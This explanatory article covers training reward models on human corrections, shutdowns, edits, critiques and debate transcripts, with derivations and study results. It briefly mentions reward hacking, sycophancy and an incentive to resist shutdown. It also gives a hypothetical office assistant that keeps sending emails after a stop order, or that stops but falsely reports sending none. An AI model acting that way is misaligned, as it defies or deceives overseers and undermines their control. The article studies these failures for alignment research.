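# Training reward models on human corrections, audits and debate transcripts

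## What is a reward model, and which records of human oversight can train one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs by estimating how a person would judge them. Developers use the scores to train another model, the policy, which chooses the outputs. They do this with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Reinforcement learning requires feedback on far more outputs than people could review, so the reward model stands in for human judges.

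Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters can prefer the wrong things. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users to an extreme degree, and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate. People who supervise AI systems also create other oversight records when they correct an action, press a stop button, edit a draft, write a critique, audit a sample of outputs or judge a debate. The hope is that reward models trained on these records will favour honesty and acceptance of correction.

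In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train simple simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. In 2018 *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, built on such early work and proposed a wider research programme, which separates learning what to achieve (the reward model's part) from learning how to achieve it (the policy's part). The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The second assumption fits some kinds of oversight record better than others. People comparing outputs only have to judge which is better, whereas people editing an output have to produce something better, and audits and debates are used because the outcomes of some tasks are hard even to judge.

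### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that became standard. They began with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of text, and hired about 40 contractors. The work then went in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
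2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the team fitted a reward model to all the pairs.
3. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so a colleague would have reversed many of the labels.

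To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs a formula that links the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with scores $r$, it gives the probability of the observed preference as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "acceptable". This makes it awkward to train on a record such as a shutdown or a failed audit, which marks one output as bad but doesn't include a better one to compare it with.

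*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula above from a theory of how people choose. In this theory, a rater perceives each answer's true score plus some random error, and picks the answer that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. Under this model, raters therefore make mistakes often on close calls and rarely on clear ones.

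Fitting the reward model means choosing its internal parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the scorer rates the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it rates the preferred answer 1 point below. In the second case, training makes a larger adjustment to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

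The formula also assumes that one scale fits everybody, which can be false even if every rater is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people each rank three answers, yet as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The same problem would arise if several supervisors made corrections by different standards.

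### The KL penalty

A policy that did nothing but raise its score would sooner or later find outputs that the reward model rates too highly. The standard brake is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training then seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

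The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each output than the starting model did. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so small scoring errors cause large changes in behaviour.

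The penalty slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of preferences in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After around 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert considers this problem "fundamental and unavoidable" wherever the reward is a learned model.

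### Who or what supplies the judgement

When people supply the preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model supplies some or all of them, often by following written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. AI feedback is attractive because it is cheaper. By Lambert's 2026 figures, one human comparison costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human data noisy but low in bias, and AI-generated data less noisy but more biased. Bias is harder to average away than noise, and language models are known, for instance, to favour their own answers.

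In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the learned reward model. It gives a reward of 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, it might check that a model's answer for the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, or that its code passes a set of tests. Developers rely on this method heavily for mathematics and programming. It is less useful for training honesty in general, because no answer key covers every case in which a system might mislead someone or leave out what they needed to know. That training requires someone's judgement, and oversight records are one way to provide it.

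A policy can learn from stored data or from its own fresh outputs. In the pipeline above, the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the policy on the stored pairs alone, with no separate reward model. Zeng and colleagues use a toy case to show what can go wrong. The starting model gives half its probability to answer A, half to B and none to C, and the only data point is that A beat B. Any policy that gives B zero probability minimises DPO's loss equally well, even one that puts most of its probability on C, which nobody rated. The KL-penalised objective rules this out, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

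In practice the difference looks modest. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on a dialogue dataset in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the policy trained on fresh outputs 42% of the time and the DPO policy 30%, with ties in the rest. Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" and says developers still use it widely because it is simple. The point matters more for oversight records than those numbers suggest, because a log of corrections is stored data about an earlier policy's mistakes. A reward model fitted to the log can score new outputs, but nobody has checked its scores on mistakes that the earlier policy never made. The obvious remedy is to keep collecting records on the current policy, which costs money.

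### What each record contains

Oversight records differ in how much they reveal, and the ordinary comparison is a useful baseline.

| Record | Who acted | What they rejected | What replaced it | Reasons given | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A paid rater | The less-liked answer | The other answer, also machine-written | Usually none | About 1 dollar, sometimes over 10 |
| Correction | A user or supervisor | An action, done or about to happen | A better action | Sometimes a remark | Low if the person is already watching; needs skill at the task |
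| Shutdown | Anyone with authority to stop the system | Whatever the system was doing or about to do | Nothing | Often none | Seconds of effort, plus the lost work |
| Edit | A writer or editor | Words or passages | The person's own wording | Implicit in the change | Minutes of skilled work |
| Critique | A reviewer, human or AI | The faults it names | Often nothing | The whole content of the record | Careful reading and writing; cheap if an AI writes it |
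| Audit finding | An expert with time and access | An output that contains an error | Sometimes the right answer | The error and the evidence for it | High per item, so auditors check few |
| Debate transcript | Two AI systems and a judge | The losing answer | The winning answer | Arguments from both sides | The judge's reading time |

The dollar figures are Lambert's; the other costs are rough descriptions of the labour involved.

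*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 taxonomy, distinguishes feedback that people give on request from feedback that they volunteer. A rater who labels whatever appears on the screen covers a known sample. A supervisor who steps in at will chooses which moments to correct, so the log over-represents cases that were bad or visible enough to prompt a response. The absence of a correction may indicate approval, but only if the supervisor was watching and could have intervened.

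Some records are easy to convert into comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats a correction as a pair, with the corrected behaviour preferred to the original, and fits it with the same Bradley-Terry loss. (A more general formula treats any intervention as a choice among the things the person could have done.) For numerical ratings, the paper uses squared error instead. It tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly robot movement and driving, and found that several kinds could compete with ordinary comparisons, though none was best in every environment. These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well corrections work. The feedback came from software that kept a correction only if it earned a higher return than the original behaviour, and human corrections may not always meet that standard.

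### Three uses of the same record

Suppose an assistant drafts an email telling a customer, "Your refund went out on Monday." The shop's manager changes this to "Your refund will go out on Friday" and adds the note "Accounts hasn't paid it yet." A developer could use this record as a label, an input or a text to imitate.

The simplest way to use the record is as a label, which pairs the draft with the edited email and marks the edited email as better. The reward model learns to predict which version is better. The manager's note isn't used, so the model has to infer from many such pairs whether the manager cared about the date, the tone or the truth.

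When the note is an input, the reward model receives it with the email and uses it to score the email. A debate transcript can be used the same way. The extra information should make scoring easier, but the model then depends on having a sound note or transcript for every new output it scores.

A reward model can also learn to write the note itself. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls models that do this generative reward models, and also describes hybrids that produce both a critique and a number. Human explanations are the obvious training material, but *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), a study of reward models that reason in words, notes that collecting a detailed rationale with each label is costly. Lambert finds that generative reward models tend to do worse than ordinary ones on tests of how well they predict preferences.

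Training a reward model on these records differs from asking an existing language model to read a record and pick a winner. The existing model is a fixed judge that learns nothing from the record, so its good results are weak evidence about a reward model trained on the same transcripts. Training a policy to write critiques or argue in debates is also different, because the record is then the system's own output.

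### Honesty, deference and two ways to fail

An honest system doesn't assert what it has reason to regard as false or hide what the overseer needs to know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of lying in language models, defines a lie as a statement that conflicts with the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will take it as true. Honesty therefore depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, while accuracy depends on whether that belief matches the facts. What counts as a belief in an AI system is disputed, and *Truthful AI* (2021) left open whether systems like GPT-3 had any. In the refund email, the manager's edit corrected a dishonest sentence if the assistant had seen the unpaid ledger, and an honest mistake if it had not. The edit looks the same in both cases, so a scorer trained on such edits may learn about accuracy but little about honesty.

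Deference means accepting correction, override or shutdown by authorised people, and corrigibility is the stable disposition to do so. Leike and colleagues list a lack of corrigibility among the problems a good reward model should remove: an agent may have an incentive to stop people from switching it off, or to cheat when no supervisor is present.

An assistant can be honest without being deferential, and the reverse. Suppose an office assistant is halfway through emailing invoices when the manager tells it to stop. If it truthfully replies that it has sent forty and is going to send the rest, it is honest but not deferential. If it stops at once but falsely reports that it has sent none, it is deferential but dishonest. With a log that records only whether the assistant stopped, the second response would get full marks despite the lie.

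Training on oversight records can also fail in two more general ways. One is reward hacking, where a policy gets a higher score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. In one of Lambert's examples, a policy repeats rare words because a quirk in the reward model's training gave them high scores.

Misgeneralisation is learning a rule that fits the training data but differs from the intended one in new situations. The manager's edited emails usually sounded cautious, so a scorer trained on the edits might learn to favour cautious-sounding emails even when the cautious version is the false one.

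## How does a correction or a shutdown become evidence about what people want?

When people shut a system down, they reject its plan without supplying a better one to compare it with. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) get around this by comparing what the person did with what they could have done instead. Someone who presses a stop button could have let the system continue. If people mostly choose what serves their aims, pressing the button is evidence that they expected the rest of the plan to be worse than stopping.

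The account starts from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from. The set may be explicit, like two videos on a screen, or implicit, like all the pushes someone could have given a robot arm. Next comes a mapping $\psi$, called the grounding, from each option to the behaviour it leads to. The mapping is necessary because a reward function $r$ scores the robot's behaviour, and a button press is something the person does. The last ingredient is a rule for how people choose, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with the reward of the resulting behaviour:

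$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures the person's rationality and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The exponential follows from a modest assumption. Suppose a person's choices earn, on average, some amount $\varepsilon$ less than the best option would. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumptions about the person. Maximising $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ while holding the average reward fixed gives

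$$\log p(c) = \beta\, r(\psi(c)) + \text{constant},$$

and taking the exponential of both sides yields the rule. A smaller shortfall $\varepsilon$ means a larger $\beta$. This makes the rule a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else about the person. It doesn't show that people actually choose this way.

Bayes' rule then turns a choice into evidence. The probability of a reward function after the choice is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of that choice under that reward function. This calculation usually takes too much compute with large neural networks, so developers fit a single reward function, as they do with comparisons.

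The same recipe covers several kinds of record. The last column shows what each choice would imply if the person were perfectly rational.

| Record | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each option stands for | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two behaviours on display | The behaviour itself | The chosen one is at least as good as the other |
| Physical correction | Any push they could have given the robot | The planned motion, bent to pass through the new position | No other push would have led to a better motion |
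| Improved trajectory | The new motion or the original | The motion itself | The new motion is at least as good as the original |
| Shutdown | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Standing still from that moment on, or finishing the plan | Stopping is at least as good as finishing |

A robot can treat a person's push as a physical correction or as an improved trajectory. Treating it as a correction means assuming that the person chose about the best push available, and the robot can learn a lot from the push if that assumption is true. Treating it as an improvement requires assuming only that the person made the trajectory better.

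### One shutdown, worked through

Suppose an office assistant is about to send a batch of emails when a supervisor presses stop. Stopping is worth 0. Under one hypothesis the emails are harmful and continuing is worth −3. Under the other they are mildly useful and continuing is worth +1. With rationality 1, the two hypotheses predict a shutdown with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27.$$

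If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the emails are harmful is now

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} \approx 0.78.$$

The probability of harm after a press depends heavily on the supervisor's rationality, $\beta$, which nobody can infer from a single press. With $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is 55%, barely above the initial 50%, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 99%. Not pressing the button is also evidence if the supervisor was watching, and the probability of harm then falls to 6%. If the supervisor was at lunch, it should stay at 50%.

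To train a reward model, a developer can turn a shutdown into a preference pair, in which the run that stopped is preferred to the same run had it continued. The developer has to estimate how the run would have continued. If a robot arm was following a planned path, the developer can use the rest of that path, but if an assistant was choosing each step as it went, the developer would have to simulate or predict the remaining steps. If the assistant was sending emails, the pair also doesn't identify which email was the problem. Training on the pair only teaches the reward model to score similar plans lower, and doesn't settle whether an agent has reason to allow the shutdown.

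A supervisor's choice between correcting a system and shutting it down can also be evidence about what they want. If they could have corrected an action but shut the system down instead, perhaps no available correction was good enough. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a grid world containing lava, where a person could either redirect a robot or turn it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava. When the person turned the robot off, a learner that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that ignored them. But when the simulated person picked between the two options at random, treating the choice as deliberate made the results worse. Real supervisors may press stop simply because the button is closer than the keyboard, so a shutdown doesn't always mean that the available corrections were inadequate.

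### What the moment of intervention adds

Most of the evidence on learning from corrections comes from robot arms in laboratories and simulated agents on small grids. Their reward functions usually weigh a handful of features, such as height above a table, and a person can see at a glance what the arm or agent is doing. The results show which inferences can work and how they go wrong, but they provide little evidence of how large the effects would be for a reward model that scores text.

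Researchers at Yale University studied the timing of corrections by asking 120 people to supervise a robot arm as it fitted shapes into colour-matched holes. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, some aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and everyone received the full bonus.

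*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used these data to predict when people would step in. A model with seven features of the robot's motion, including smoothness and directness, did better than one with only path efficiency. Earlier work had usually applied the exponential rule to efficiency alone, so people's decisions to intervene seem to be more complicated than that work assumed. Timing also helped to infer where the person wanted the arm to go, provided that the method was given only the start of the push and the push didn't come at the very end of the motion. Timing added nothing once the method was also given the point where the person let go, which was usually very close to the goal.

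The group had also found that people stepped in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, so an intervention is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) went further and built preference pairs from behavior before and after each intervention. It used 876 corrections from the same experiment, all made before the last tenth of the planned motion.

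After the intervention, the corrected motion counts as better than the part of the plan it replaced. Wang tried comparing the average value of the two motions, and also matching them at 30 points and comparing each point separately. Before the intervention there is only one motion, so the pairs compare the robot's behaviour at different moments. One version assumes the behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment counts as better than the next. Another assumes the behaviour improved up to a peak and then got worse, and estimates where the peak was.

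Each set of pairs trained a small neural network to assign a value to the robot's behaviour at each moment. Nobody can observe a person's true values directly, so Wang tested the networks on two related tasks. Goal inference means working out where the shape should go. Its score is the KL divergence between the inferred goal and the true one, with 0 as a perfect match. Correction forecasting means predicting how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. These are the scores from the runs that Wang used to choose between designs:

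| Source of the pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole motions | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After: point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before: peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 |

Behaviour after the intervention was best for identifying the goal, and behaviour before it was best for forecasting. This makes sense because the correction shows where the person wanted the shape to go, while the lead-up shows what was making them impatient. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. Perhaps an intervention is evidence that things had recently got worse, but not much evidence of how the person would rank the whole motion.

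A combined model kept two value functions, one from the point-by-point pairs and one from the steady-decline pairs. In the final comparison, it had the lowest goal inference error and the second-lowest forecasting error, but it didn't differ significantly from the best single-source model on either task. It did about as well on people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

The method would probably perform worse in practice than these results suggest. Training used the true goal of each trial as a target, and an ordinary log of corrections doesn't include that label. Every motion in the forecasting test ended in an intervention, so the models only had to predict when the intervention would come, not whether there would be one. Wang also didn't train a robot on the learned values, so we don't yet know whether they would improve its behaviour.

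### Better doesn't mean ideal

People often can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studied two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong part of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push moved that arm towards the right place but squeezed or stretched the bag. A second push, on the other arm, restored the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push looks like evidence that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

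The team's method evaluates the pushes together. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the rewards of the intermediate motions, giving earlier ones less weight, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this total with the highest total any sequence of pushes could have achieved. A reward function is more probable if the person's total is close to the highest.

Nine people used pushes to try to convey one of three candidate reward functions. Interpreting the pushes as a sequence identified the right function 82% of the time, compared with 53% when using only the final motion and 31% when treating each push as independent, which is about as good as guessing. Using only the final motion worked nearly as well as using the sequence in a simpler simulated task with one robot, where people could correct almost everything.

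The study was small, and the researchers told participants which preferences to convey. Still, the 31% figure is a reason not to split a supervisor's session into separate training pairs. It is safer to infer from a single correction only that the new version is better than the old one.

### Guessing the options wrongly

The choice rule compares what a person did with the other things they could have done, and the list of those alternatives is usually a guess. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping stands out, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

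*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but who struggles with the joystick and can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. An example with invented numbers shows how much the robot's inference depends on the options it assumes the person has. Suppose each quarter of a cup spilled loses one point if the person wants the coffee upright and earns one point if the person wants it spilled. Both aims are equally likely at first, and the rationality parameter is 1. The person spills three quarters of the cup.

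- If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled zero, one, two, three or four quarters, it ends up 88% confident that they wanted a spill.
- If it knows that the only options were three quarters or the whole cup, it ends up 73% confident that they wanted the coffee upright.

Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm such errors do by simulating a person who demonstrated a path across a grid with patches of lava. They measured regret, the reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the person's true options. Median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong guess often did no harm.

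Mean regret was highest, at 2.06, when the best path was unavailable to the person and the robot's list was missing some of the person's options. It was 0.23 when the best path was still unavailable but the list included everything the person could do. In the extreme cases, the person's choice was the worst path on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted and favoured long routes through lava.

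Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small one. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. Their method considers only alternatives that are similar to what the person did or simpler, such as the same motion with small random errors or with fewer joystick movements. In a test with ten students on three tasks whose controls made a good demonstration impossible, it recovered the intended reward function more accurately than a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

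These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A long list does little harm when the person could have done the best thing on it, and in the simulations it helped slightly on average. It is risky when they couldn't, as in the coffee example. Both teams tested full demonstrations, but the same formula covers corrections, and the risky case is probably common in supervision. A reviewer with two minutes may fix a typo in a report and miss a false figure. A scorer built on the assumption that the reviewer considered every possible change will treat the figure as approved.

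### When the model lacks the feature that matters

Even the right list of options won't help if the reward function has no term for what the person cares about. In an experiment from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), people corrected a robot that was carrying a cup at the wrong angle. Its reward function had a term for height above the table but none for the cup's angle. Turning the cup upright also changed its height a little, so a standard method would infer a preference about height that the person didn't have.

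The remedy is to estimate $\beta$ afresh for each correction. The method finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the assumed penalty on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so $\hat{\beta}$ is high and the robot learns from the push. If the person lowers the cup by twisting it, which is inefficient, $\hat{\beta}$ is low and the robot learns little from the change in height.

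In a study with 12 participants, this significantly reduced regret on tasks where the relevant feature was missing, but made no significant difference on tasks where it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning.

The method can still fail when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. Some of the resulting paths also stayed away from a laptop. The reward function had a term for the laptop but none for people, so the method attributed those paths to the laptop with high confidence. Something similar could happen with text. If the false claims that reviewers remove also tend to sound boastful, a reward model that detects tone well and falsehood badly can attribute every removal to tone with high confidence, so checking its confidence won't reveal the error.

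Ignoring a puzzling correction also doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. In an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person teaches the feature directly, for instance by moving the robot's arm from right above the laptop to somewhere well clear of it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along that path. This is difficult because moving the arm changes many things at once, including its posture and its distance from every other object on the table.

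In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) proposed correcting the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the object the person moved can explain the improvement.

Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of their models learned that the laptop was the object that mattered when trained on corrections to the robot's motion. When trained on edits to the scene, a model that scored the robot's position relative to each object came close to the right answer. Two models that were more flexible also marked too wide an area as forbidden, and the earlier method failed to connect the problem with the laptop. The researchers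 made all the edits themselves and have not yet run a study with other users.

The idea might also work for text. In the refund example, a developer could keep the sentence "Your refund went out on Monday" and change the ledger. If a reviewer accepts the sentence when the ledger shows a payment and rejects it when it doesn't, tone can't explain the difference, because the wording is identical.

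## How are human edits and written critiques of text used to train reward models?

The simplest way to train a reward model on edits is to label each edited text as better than its original, as in the refund example.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used human edits to train reward models for writing quality. One AI-written paragraph in their data describes someone sitting in a car during a storm, waiting for a phone call. An experienced writer cut "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart" from a sentence about the rain intensifying, broke up a long sentence about a woman struggling with her umbrella, and made several other changes. The paragraph's score for writing quality rose from 3.3 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10.

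This paragraph yields four training examples. Two show both versions, in opposite orders, and label the edited version as better. The other two each show one version with its score.

The dataset contained 1,282 edited paragraphs, 1,000 of them for training. The best reward model was a small model built on ModernBERT-Large. Across five datasets of writing comparisons, it picked the better text 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 60.5% for a general-purpose reward model and 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 used as a fixed judge.

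Some of that lead comes from recognising AI-written text. In one dataset, every pair consists of a paragraph by an award-winning author and an AI imitation. The new reward model scored 99.8% on this dataset, but an AI-text detector scored 100%. Without this dataset, the averages are 67.9% for the new model, 53.0% for the general-purpose one and 63.5% for o3, so training on edits still helped, though by less.

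Nine professional writers ranked different versions of 100 AI drafts and agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. Individual writers agreed with the model 55% of the time when its scores for two versions were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when the scores were more than three points apart.

### What an edit pair leaves out

Each paragraph had about eight edits, but a pair records only that the final version is better. The storm example doesn't show whether the simile mattered more than the long sentence, or whether one of the edits made things worse. A reward model can learn some of this from many pairs. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the edits one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, though the model had trained only on untouched and fully edited versions.

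The pair also leaves out the writer's reasons, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations based on a few examples from professional writers. Adding these to the training inputs raised the accuracy of a much larger reward model from 57.6% to 70.2%, even though it was given no explanations during the test. The writers' own explanations might have helped more, since Claude's were guesses.

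People can also mark the words they object to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and each step became a preference pair. The 277 responses yielded 1,303 pairs. Annotation took only 9% longer than choosing between two responses, perhaps because annotators had to read both responses carefully anyway.

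The team used the pairs to train a policy directly, without a reward model. Human judges gave it an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a policy trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first policy would beat the second about 73% of the time. But a policy trained on pairs of each original and its final rewrite scored 1612, which isn't significantly lower. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from using targeted rewrites, and little from separating the steps.

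### When an edit counts as a preference

In an ordinary comparison, a model writes the two answers independently. In an edit pair, a person makes the second text out of the first, so it isn't obvious that the Bradley-Terry formula applies. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a condition under which it does. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives $y$ in reply to $x$ changes it to $y'$. The condition is

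$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL-penalised objective that replaces the reward with a cost, $c(x,y)$, the amount of editing users are expected to do. If that policy is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users must be three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$.

The same pair can arise in two ways. Either the starting model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. Dividing the probability of the first by the total, and substituting the condition, gives

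$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $-c/\beta$ as the score. Under this assumption, the reward model learns to predict how little further editing a text needs, so it doesn't penalize false sentences that users leave unedited because they never notice them.

### HelpSteer3: critiques first, then edits

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques and edits on a much larger scale. The team, at NVIDIA, recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five annotators critiqued each response, usually after also reading a rival response, and could look up facts online. Other annotators then edited some of the responses to fix the faults. After filtering, the dataset contained critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

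The team trained three models from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One writes critiques, one uses critiques to edit a response, and one is a reward model that scores the edits. The reward model's training data came from 3,274 responses. Each pair compared a good edit, which followed the critiques, with either the unedited response or a bad edit, in which the annotator had ignored the critiques and changed something else. This teaches the reward model to check whether an edit addresses the faults described in the critiques.

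The pairs with no edit were meant to discourage the editing model from copying its input. Human editors leave most words alone, so a model that learns by imitation can predict most of an edited text by copying the original. The editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, but stopped doing so after reinforcement learning against the reward model.

On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, critiques and edits raised a strong model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. The score was already 86.4 before reinforcement learning with the reward model, so that step added only 0.6, which is within the margin of error of about 1.5. The critiques seem to have mattered more, since an editing model trained on the same edits without critiques scored 84.5, slightly worse than the unedited responses. On a benchmark of easier requests, though, the editing model did better without critiques. The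 system reached 92.7 when it generated many drafts and critiques per request and used a separate reward model to choose the best response.

### The right choice for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards the model only for choosing correctly, and a random guess is right half the time, so a model can earn plenty of reward while writing poor critiques. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

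*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One response broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 checked both points and chose the other response. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but it gave credit for the emoji and for a heading that said the advertisements were under 100 characters. It might well have given the same credit to a false heading, which is a serious weakness in a scorer meant to reward honesty.

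Models often make the correct choice but give a flawed critique to support it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

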